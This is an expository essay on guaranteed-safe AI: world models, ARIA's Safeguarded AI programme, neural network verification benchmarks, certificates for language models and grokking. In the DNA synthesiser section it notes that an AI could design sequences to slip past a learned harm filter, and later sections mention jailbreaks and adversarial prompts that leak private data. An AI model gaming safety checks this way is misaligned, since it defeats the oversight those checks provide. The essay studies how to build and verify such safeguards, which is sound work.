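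Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, epidemics and particle physics. The paper places this manual approach at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from the laws of physics, and a model that experts wrote and audited fits level 3 much better.

When an AI system deals with users, economies or ecosystems, people may be unable to write its world model by hand. A language model could instead write it as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code that includes random choices. People can read such a program, so its level depends on how thoroughly they audit it. The main difficulty is getting it to predict accurately. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

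### A DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds molecules from a specified sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Dalrymple and colleagues include a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among their easy early targets. One of their ambitious examples is an AI that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. The second example needs a very different specification because it must cover any sequence, not only certain pathogens.

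Start with a list $L$ of banned sequences. The specification can be exact:

$$\text{if the machine makes } x,\ \text{then no } \ell\in L\ \text{occurs anywhere in } x$$

A program meets this specification for orders of any length if it compares every banned sequence with every position in an order and refuses the order when it finds a match. The proof is that a banned sequence inside $x$ must start at some position, and the program checks every position. This argument concerns only the program's decisions, so it doesn't depend on biology or any other facts about the world.

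To be a statement about molecules, it needs a model of the machine that makes them. Engineers have to assume that the valves deliver the letters the software requests, that chemical errors don't turn a permitted sequence into a banned one, and that nobody has bypassed the check. They can write these assumptions down and test them, much as they would for the tank.

The list catches only the sequences on it, but small variants of them may be just as dangerous. A sequence of 200 letters has 600 variants that differ from it in one letter and 179,100 that differ in two. The specification can cover such variants by requiring the machine to refuse anything within $k$ changes of a listed sequence. This requirement is still exact, and a program can still be proved to meet it. But the proof doesn't show that sequences more than $k$ changes away are harmless, which is what the designers care about.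 No value of $k$ is right for every sequence, because changing one letter may disable a dangerous sequence, while a very different sequence may do similar damage.

The next step is to replace distance with a learned score. A neural network $h$ estimates how likely a sequence is to be harmful, and the specification forbids making any $x$ with $h(x)$ above some threshold. This is level 4, a logical rule that depends on a network. Engineers can prove that the machine follows this rule, but the guarantee is only as good as $h$. A miss rate measured in tests doesn't apply when someone deliberately searches for a dangerous sequence with a low score. An AI that designs sequences to pass the filter would find such errors very efficiently, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

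The ambitious example would need a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. No adequate model exists, so there is not yet a claim to prove, even though the goal is clear.

The designers could also reverse the list and let the machine make only sequences that biologists have approved. This rule is conservative, meaning that it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The proof is as easy as for the banned list, and the machine refuses all unknown sequences. However, it would also refuse the sequences needed for most new research. The example in the paper explicitly requires the system to accept beneficial sequences as well as reject harmful ones, so the designers would again need biology to judge sequences that aren't on the list. An approved list might suit a hospital that makes the same fifty diagnostic sequences every week, but it would not suit a research laboratory.

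### Modelling people as sets of behaviours

People are part of the environment of almost any AI system, and nobody can predict them well. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that an accurate one would itself amount to AGI. They propose giving up on prediction. The world model would contain, for each person, a set $B$ of behaviours that the person might show, and the verifier would have to establish safety for every one of them:

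$$\min_{b\in B}\,P(\text{safe}\mid\pi,b)\ \ge\ 0.999999$$

Each behaviour $b$ may itself involve chance, but, as with the tank's inflow, the model does not assign probabilities to the possible behaviours.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 2 metres from the path of a car. A predictive model might put the chance that she steps out at 1%, and the guarantee would then depend on that number. A set model might assume only that she can move in any direction, at any time, at up to 3 metres per second. She could then reach the car's path in two-thirds of a second. To be sure of stopping before that, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can drive at no more than about 17 km/h, even with no reaction time. This guarantee doesn't depend on how likely she is to step out, but it requires the car to drive very slowly whenever someone is standing this close to its path.

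Engineers can shrink the set, for example by assuming that adults on the pavement don't leap into the road without turning first. A smaller set lets the car go faster, but the proof then relies on a stronger assumption about people, which somebody has to show is true.

The method works for physical safety because bodies can only move so fast. No equally simple limit applies to what someone might do after reading a paragraph of text. If the set contains every possible reaction to a chatbot's advice, it contains harmful reactions to any advice, so only a chatbot that stays silent will pass.

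### Keeping a distribution over theories

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the paper, starts from the observation that a trained model is often confidently wrong in new situations. His remedy, which he has called a "cautious scientist AI", is to keep many theories and weight each by how well it explains the data. If $D$ is the data and $T$ ranges over theories, the estimated probability that an action $x$ does harm is

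$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,T)$$

For example, suppose there are two theories about a family of proteins. Under theory A one in a hundred is toxic, under theory B one in ten, and the two start out equally plausible. A laboratory tests 20 of the proteins and finds all of them harmless. The chance of that result is about 0.82 under A and 0.12 under B, so the probability of B falls from 50% to about 13%. The estimated risk for the next protein is then $0.87\times0.01+0.13\times0.1$, or about 2.2%. A system that used only the more likely theory would have put the risk at 1%. The less likely theory contributes more than half of the estimate, so the system stays cautious as long as that theory remains plausible.

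For realistic theories, the sum has far too many terms to compute. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways to approximate it. One trains a neural network, called a generative flow network, to generate each theory with roughly its probability given the data. The other, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a population of candidate theories and reweights them as observations arrive. Both should approach the right distribution with more computing power. So that people can inspect the theories, training could favour those that change little when translated into ordinary language and back.

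This is probably the most attractive option for domains without an expert-written model, but its guarantee is only asymptotic, like those from verifiers at levels 6 and 7. The weights also cover only theories that the system can express, so if the true theory is not among them, all the probability goes to wrong ones. And data tend to be scarcest where safety matters most. For example, nobody runs the experiments that would show which unknown pathogens spread between people.

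When the probabilities for a quantity would be guesswork, a model can use a set of possible values instead, while still using probabilities for other quantities. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian uncertainty. A British government programme set out to build, among other things, a language for world models that can express both kinds of uncertainty.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

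David Dalrymple began the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research in the United Kingdom. The programme has a budget of £59 million, started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", which Innovate UK KTN's notice of the first call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, describes as an AI that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents, with the kind of guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

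The work had three parts: a common language and toolkit for world models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to produce them; and applications. ARIA (2024) began with £3.5 million for the theory behind the toolkit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an archived project list, names 22 theory teams, including Alessandro Abate's at Oxford on certifying AI agents and Mirco Giacobbe's at Birmingham on certificates for systems that involve chance. Many of the others work in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Together they were to write a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and later AI systems would write world models. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of the 22 projects as closed.

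ARIA next offered £14.2 million for software and expected to fund three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Nine teams started work on applications in spring 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The intended uses included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains.

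In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled its plan to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine learning. It had already funded a first phase in which teams prepared full proposals. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the needed abilities. ARIA moved the money to a broader toolkit. Early in 2026 it also dropped the second round of applications in physical systems, though existing projects could finish, and made cybersecurity the main focus.

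Dalrymple became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a later interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple explained why he had lowered his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe to 5% and turned towards moral realism as a route to aligned AI.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons why the programme would now try to make society more resilient instead. AI had progressed faster than the programme's founders expected, and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, describes the original hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available as falsified.

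The revised plan's modelling goals are still ambitious. Ammann compares the intended language to the relational model of 1970, which most databases still use, and wants the new language to cover discrete and continuous systems, chance, Knightian uncertainty and neural networks. A specification written in this language might limit how much an AI's actions can raise the probability of harm compared with the AI doing nothing. This suits a power grid, which has some risk of a blackout whatever the AI does.

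She also expects that once AI does the proving, people will have to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully. The toolkit should therefore help people state what they want and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. A separate strand concerns how groups who disagree about acceptable risk could settle on one specification, a question that can't be answered with mathematics alone.

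The cybersecurity call offered £20 million to teams to build production-grade components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* says that teams of attackers would then test the results. By late 2026 the toolkit was still being built, and ARIA was backing eight such projects with £22 million, on targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

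ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, and has published nothing to suggest that the world models for energy or medicine had failed. But the change moves the demonstrations to the domain where world models are easiest to write. A model for a firewall consists mostly of what a program may receive and what an attacker may do, while a model of a clinical trial has to represent patients, which is harder. If the eight projects succeed, they will show that AI makes proofs about software easy to produce, but they will do little to show how to model domains like energy and medicine.

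### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, who doubted in 2024 that formal verification would protect against major AI threats any time soon, concentrated on that modelling question. Ammann, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro co-wrote the framework paper, and what they wrote there, together with Ammann's later plan for ARIA, directly answers most of his points.

His most basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that the design of its landing computer was free of certain errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and on one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

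The three co-authors accept that a guarantee is relative to a model. They respond that the result should reflect the model's uncertainty, and that proofs based on physics can extend verification down to sensors, actuators and memory, so that less remains outside it. This is a fair answer for engineered devices. Dickson's point applies to them too, but engineers can measure how often a sensor fails and quantify what the proof leaves out. In an open-ended setting, nobody can quantify this or even list everything that might go wrong.

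Dickson also argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model and that the data are too poor. He thinks predicting what a new virus does to a human body would require simulating both over years. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of 2 billion atoms, chosen because it was about as simple as a cell can be. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating that many cells for a year in the same detail would take roughly $10^{18}$ times as much computation, not counting the interactions between them. He expects misinformation to be even harder to model, because the model would have to include the people who read it.

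Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. They argue that if such an AI is possible, it must also be possible to model the world accurately enough to plan in it. This argument has some force, but a model good enough for an attacker to make one plan work need not be good enough to rule out every plan that would work, which is what a guarantee requires.

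The better reply is that safety often doesn't require precise prediction. The approved list makes a synthesiser safe without simulating cells, and knowing a pedestrian's top speed removes the need to predict what she intends to do. The objection therefore matters mainly where a conservative rule would make the system useless, as with general research in biology or a chatbot that talks to everyone.

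Dickson adds that if such guarantees were practical, they would already exist, because a drone that provably couldn't crash would be worth a fortune. The co-authors explain that proofs have needed scarce and expensive specialists, whom AI could largely replace. Ammann points to an American military research programme in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attack by professional testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. The cost of such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system. Expense is a good explanation for why verified software is rare, but not for why there are no proofs about disease or persuasion, where the model is missing and cheaper proofs won't supply one.

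The last objection is that a proof covers a physical device only as designed, so somebody has to keep inspecting the real one to confirm that it still matches the design. Omohundro and his co-authors would build much of the inspection into the hardware, through tamper detection and chips that expire. They also cite nuclear treaties as evidence that parties who distrust each other can cooperate if each can verify what the other does. That precedent partly supports Dickson, because verifying those treaties has often required repeated visits by inspectors. Ammann lists as open the closely related problem of giving someone who receives a proof good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them.

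This objection applies fully even to narrow, well-understood machines. A synthesiser with a flawless proof that it will not make anything on its banned list is safe only until its owner replaces the control board. Regular inspection seems feasible for a limited number of licensed synthesisers, but much less so for every drone and AI chip in the world.

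## Proving properties of a neural network as it stands

A trained network's weights completely define a mathematical function, so people can try to prove properties of that function without finding out how it works. A neural network verifier takes the network, a set of possible inputs and a condition on the outputs. It proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds an input that breaks it, or stops without an answer.

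Most of the theorems concern small changes to an image. Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that a network gives label $k$ for image $x$, and let $c$ be the label with the highest score. The network is locally robust at $x$, with radius $\varepsilon$, if

$$f_c(x')>f_k(x')\quad\text{for every } k\ne c\text{ and every } x'\text{ with } \max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

In other words, the label stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Researchers study this property because attackers can often make a network mislabel an image with changes too slight for a person to notice.

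A common choice of $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, one step of brightness. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and each can stay the same or move one step up or down. One theorem therefore covers about $3^{3072}$, or $10^{1466}$, different images. That is far more than anyone could test, but still a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{7398}$ possible images of that size.

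Local robustness guarantees much less than safety. It doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere. The theorem also covers only images close to one given image, and nobody yet has the images that a car's camera will record next year. Like the statement that the tank controller closes the inlet at readings of 9 or more, the theorem relates inputs to outputs and doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

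### Splitting into cases

A network with two neurons is enough to show why such proofs are hard:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

This is the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ lies between 0 and 1. The simplest way to find the range automatically is interval arithmetic, which passes a lowest and a highest value through the network one operation at a time. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic treats the neurons separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that they can't both be positive.

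Splitting on the sign of $x$ gives the true maximum. If $x\ge 0$, the second neuron gives 0 and $y=x$. If $x\le 0$, the first gives 0 and $y=-x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1. The same method works for any ReLU network, because once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network is linear and standard software can find its maximum. But a network with $m$ neurons can require up to $2^m$ cases, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

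*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that tries to avoid most of these cases. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, corrects such mismatches as it runs, and splits into cases only when necessary.

To prove that $y$ stays below 1.5 in the example, the solver looks for a counterexample with $y\ge 1.5$. It might start with $x=0$ and outputs of 1 and 0.5 for the two neurons. These add up to 1.5, but they are wrong because ReLU of 0 is 0. Raising $x$ to 1 makes the first neuron consistent, but the second neuron then has to output 0, which brings $y$ down to 1. If the repairs keep failing, the solver splits on the sign of $x$, finds a contradiction in both cases, and concludes that there is no counterexample.

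*Reluplex* tested the solver on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 45 networks have 300 neurons each, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle. A typical property is that the network gives a certain kind of advice whenever the other aircraft's position and speed fall within given ranges. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original runs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

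### Propagating bounds

Much of this progress came from better bounds. The CROWN family of methods passes linear functions of the input through the network instead of fixed numbers. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, it gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le (x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le(-x+1)/2$. Adding these cancels $x$ and gives $y\le 1$. Linear bounds give the exact answer here without any splitting because they account for how both neurons depend on $x$.

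The choice of $\alpha$ can matter a lot. The earlier network was $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, where $s$ is the sum of two inputs between 0 and 1. Since $s$ is never negative, the first term is just $s$, and the lower bound on the second ReLU gives $g\le s-2\alpha(s-1)$. Setting $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$ proves only that $g$ is at most 2. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the right-hand side is 1 for every $s$, which proves that $g$ is at most 1, its true maximum. A version called α-CROWN uses gradients to search for good values of $\alpha$, much as training does for weights.

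Linear bounds can still fail to give a function's true maximum. For example, $|x|-|2x|$, written with four ReLUs, has a maximum of 0 for $x$ between −1 and 1. The best linear upper bound on $|x|$ is 1, and the best linear bounds on $-|2x|$ give a maximum of 0, so the method proves only that the difference is at most 1.

Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole input set. If they don't settle the question, it splits the set, or fixes the sign of one neuron's input, and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. In the last example, one split at $x=0$ is enough, since the function is $-x$ on one side and $x$ on the other. The method still needs exponentially many parts in the worst case, but good bounds often settle a part that contains an enormous number of sign combinations.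 Given enough time, the method settles any question of this kind about a ReLU network.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the network's size matters much less. The engineer first replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which adds random noise to the image many times, asks the network for a label each time, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, and a noisy copy gets label $c$ with probability $p>\tfrac12$. The smoothed classifier then returns $c$ for every image within a Euclidean distance of

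$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$. For $p=0.99$, $r$ is about $2.33\sigma$. In the worst case, the 1% of noisy copies with other labels all lie beyond a flat boundary on one side of the image, 2.33 standard deviations away. Someone would have to move the image all the way to that boundary before half of its noisy copies got another label.

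Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the engineer estimates it from samples, which makes the guarantee statistical. If all of $n$ noisy copies get label $c$, then $p\ge 0.01^{1/n}$ with 99% confidence. A thousand copies give a radius of about $2.6\sigma$, and a million give only $4.4\sigma$. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so anyone who relies on it has to deploy that classifier and run the network many times on each image.

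### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares verifiers on a shared set of problems. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from the seven that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately basic entry, which tried an attack and then linear bounds without branching, solved 1,551 on a machine without a graphics processor.

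The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice for given ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | One class for a whole region of sentence representations | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
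| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel value and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after changes of 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty depends on a network's architecture as well as its size. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third of the problems unsolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies activations together. The people who set these problems had already made the transformers easier to verify by using two or three layers, three attention heads and a simpler normalisation step, and these transformers classify only about 60% of images correctly. They had also removed the problems that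 basic linear bounds could solve, so the table somewhat understates the tool's ability. Even so, a language model with a trillion parameters is more than ten million times as large as these transformers.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network, trained on a set of small photographs in ten classes called CIFAR-10, labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, a verifier can also prove that the label stays the same under changes of 2/255. For a similar network trained for changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

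The safeNLP problems come closest to chatbots. One of the two networks decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning, used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The verifier then had to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the same class. A proof covers infinitely many points, but a new paraphrase can fall outside the box. A counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model, which is by far the largest part of the system.

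The competition also shows how much trust these proofs still require. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. But VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to deliver a proof that a separate program can check, so a claimed proof stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and infers the range of outputs from them. Its author calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited it with 204 of them. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may be right, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Mistakes on the transformer problems would probably go unnoticed because the designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples.

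Vibecheck, the second-place tool, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers had AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, write it over two months. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to let AI do the proving, but Vibecheck lacks the small independent checker that would make it safe to trust what the AI wrote.

Rounding is another gap, because many verifiers treat arithmetic on real numbers as exact, while computers round at every step and different software can round differently. Ladner and colleagues used one fixed version of the software to judge counterexamples, but acknowledge that the answer can still depend on such details for inputs very close to a boundary. Rounding is much less likely to invalidate a proof that has some margin.

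### Certificates for language models

For language models, researchers have mostly settled for weaker claims. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on the chance that a model's reply to a given prompt breaks a rule. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so a program can add up the probabilities of the replies it has examined. If replies with a total probability of 0.3 break the rule and others with a total of 0.5 keep it, the chance of a violation is between 0.3 and 0.5, because the remaining replies, with a total of 0.2, could all keep the rule or all break it.

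To make a claim about many prompts, *BEAVER* samples 300 per task from a distribution that combines requests with adversarial instructions, and reports, at 95% and 99% confidence, the share that is risky. *Lumos* (2025) introduces a programming language for describing such distributions. The user represents possible prompts as a graph, and the program turns random parts of it into prompts. Using this language and a verifier for single prompts, *Lumos* found that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

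Both results are lower limits on the risk. *BEAVER* counts a prompt as not risky if its bounds don't settle the question, so its figure can only be too low, apart from sampling error. This is the right way to prove that a model is unsafe, but a safety guarantee needs an upper limit, which would require counting the unsettled prompts as risky. With only 300 prompts, that upper limit would be about 1% at 95% confidence even if none of them were risky.

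Randomised smoothing also works for text, but it takes a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to detecting harmful prompts when attackers change some tokens or add a suffix. Certifying each of 50 prompts took a million samples, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate has 99% confidence on its own, so if the errors were independent, the chance that all 50 are right could be as low as 61%.

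Statistical certificates for language models also need a way to decide which replies are harmful, and the judge is often another model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for a judge's mistakes by calibrating it against human labels, but any bias in those labels carries over, and the paper warns against relying on such certificates alone when the stakes are high. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies the judges themselves. Its test cases may include jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but the guarantee assumes that deployment cases come from the same distribution as the certification cases, which is no longer true if someone invents a new kind of jailbreak. Local robustness covers every input within a small radius, however unlikely, so within that radius it also holds against an adversary.

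### What complexity and Rice's theorem rule out

No verifier is likely to be fast on every network. The standard argument starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. An example of a clause is "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 otherwise. The sum of one such neuron per clause is 0 exactly when every clause is true. Adding $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each variable $x$ rules out inputs between 0 and 1, because this term is 0 at both ends and positive in between.

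A verifier that could always quickly tell whether some input makes both sums 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most specialists believe is impossible. But this applies only to the hardest cases. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. A trained network may be much easier or harder to verify than its size suggests, and engineers often find out only by trying.

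Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "yes". Given any program $P$, we could write a second program that runs $P$ without showing its output and then prints "yes". From the checker's answer, we could tell whether $P$ ever stops, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

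Rice's theorem still allows many proofs about particular programs, like the one about the tank controller. It doesn't apply to a fixed ReLU network with a bounded set of inputs, because the network always stops after the same number of steps and a verifier can check all $2^m$ cases, however long that takes. The theorem becomes relevant if an AI can write and run arbitrary programs with no limit on time or memory. Even then, its developers can restrict it to programs that come with a proof.

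### What guaranteed safe AI takes and adds

Guaranteed safe AI can take its verifiers from this field. A sound proof from bound propagation reaches level 9 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, at least for small networks. Their framework adds a world model and a specification about outcomes.

Some verification researchers have started to do the same. VNN-COMP mostly examines networks on their own, which Sasaki et al. call open-loop, while their category of the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition examines networks as parts of systems that change over time. VNN-COMP also includes a few problems of this second kind. In one set, the designers combined a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety condition into a single network with a few thousand parameters. The verifier has to prove that the states marked as safe satisfy the condition and that a system in one of those states will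 still be in one after the next step, which is the water tank argument applied to a network. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the property for six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

Another set concerns a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. The verifier must prove that a certain function of the drone's state falls at every step, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl, so that the drone settles. Two tools solved all 80 problems. But the model of the drone's motion is a small trained network that only approximates the physics, so someone still has to show how far a real drone can depart from it.

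The systems in these problems have at most six numbers in their state, and the networks are tiny. A language model is a much larger network and acts in a much larger world. Knowing what the network computes could help with the network's size if it lets a proof skip most of the cases, but it would not supply the missing world model.

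## What physicists learn from small networks

Physicists who study small networks pick a task with a known answer and look for a quantity that tracks the change in the network's behaviour. They then write a theory that leaves out almost everything else and test its predictions on new training runs. The best-studied case is grokking on modular addition. In modular addition, you add two numbers, divide by a fixed number called the modulus, and keep only the remainder. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so 8 + 7 = 3.

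Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on such tasks. The late jump from memorising to solving unseen examples is puzzling because the training error is already close to zero, so the network seems to have nothing left to learn from the training examples.

### The clock

On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Adding them gives 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. A full turn ends where it started, so there is no need to calculate a remainder.

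In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a version of this method in a one-layer transformer that adds with modulus 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get nearly all the others right.

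The network stores each number as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$, where $w=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ sets how far round the dial each step of 1 goes. It can then add angles with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

For each possible answer $c$, the network computes a score, $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is 1 if $c$ is right and lower otherwise. With a single dial, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network therefore uses five dials, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on some dials is far away on others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

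Nanda and colleagues found the dials by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to the network's weights. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the table that turns numbers into activations, and later layers made significant use of only five. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, they removed each of the five in turn from the outputs, which raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered it by 70%. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the outputs. That is strong evidence for the interpretation, but a proof about the network would also have to account for the other 5%.

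They then used this interpretation to study the network's training. The restricted loss measures how well the network does using only the five frequencies, and the excluded loss measures how well it does on its training examples when those frequencies, and so the clock, are removed. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised its training examples. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 its test results barely changed, but the excluded loss rose, so the network was relying more and more on the clock even for examples it had memorised. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay is a common training rule that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, which favours solutions with smaller weights. Without it, or some other pressure towards simplicity, these networks didn't grok.

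Someone who looked only at test results at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that the network couldn't add, although it had already developed most of the mechanism for addition. However, Nanda and colleagues could tell which frequencies to measure only by examining the finished network, and they couldn't predict when the test results would suddenly improve.

### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and a colleague trained similar networks with modulus 59. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, and it can use attention to do this. In some networks, the researchers fixed attention at a constant value, so the network could only average the two points on the circle and pass the result to ReLU neurons.

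The network can add two numbers on the 12-hour dial by averaging their positions. The midpoint between 8 and 7, which add up to 3 on the dial, lies at 225 degrees. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which have the same sum, lies directly opposite, at 45 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs with the answer 3 lie on this one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, and the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza. To read off the answer, the network has to treat opposite directions alike. This requires an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute.

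The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The scores show the same weakness:

$$\text{clock: }\cos w(a+b-c)\qquad\text{pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is zero when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other on a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

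The extra factor also let Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart. In the network with constant attention, reduced to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. They then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between pizza and clock, much like that between two phases of matter. Wider networks required a larger share of ordinary attention to produce the clock.

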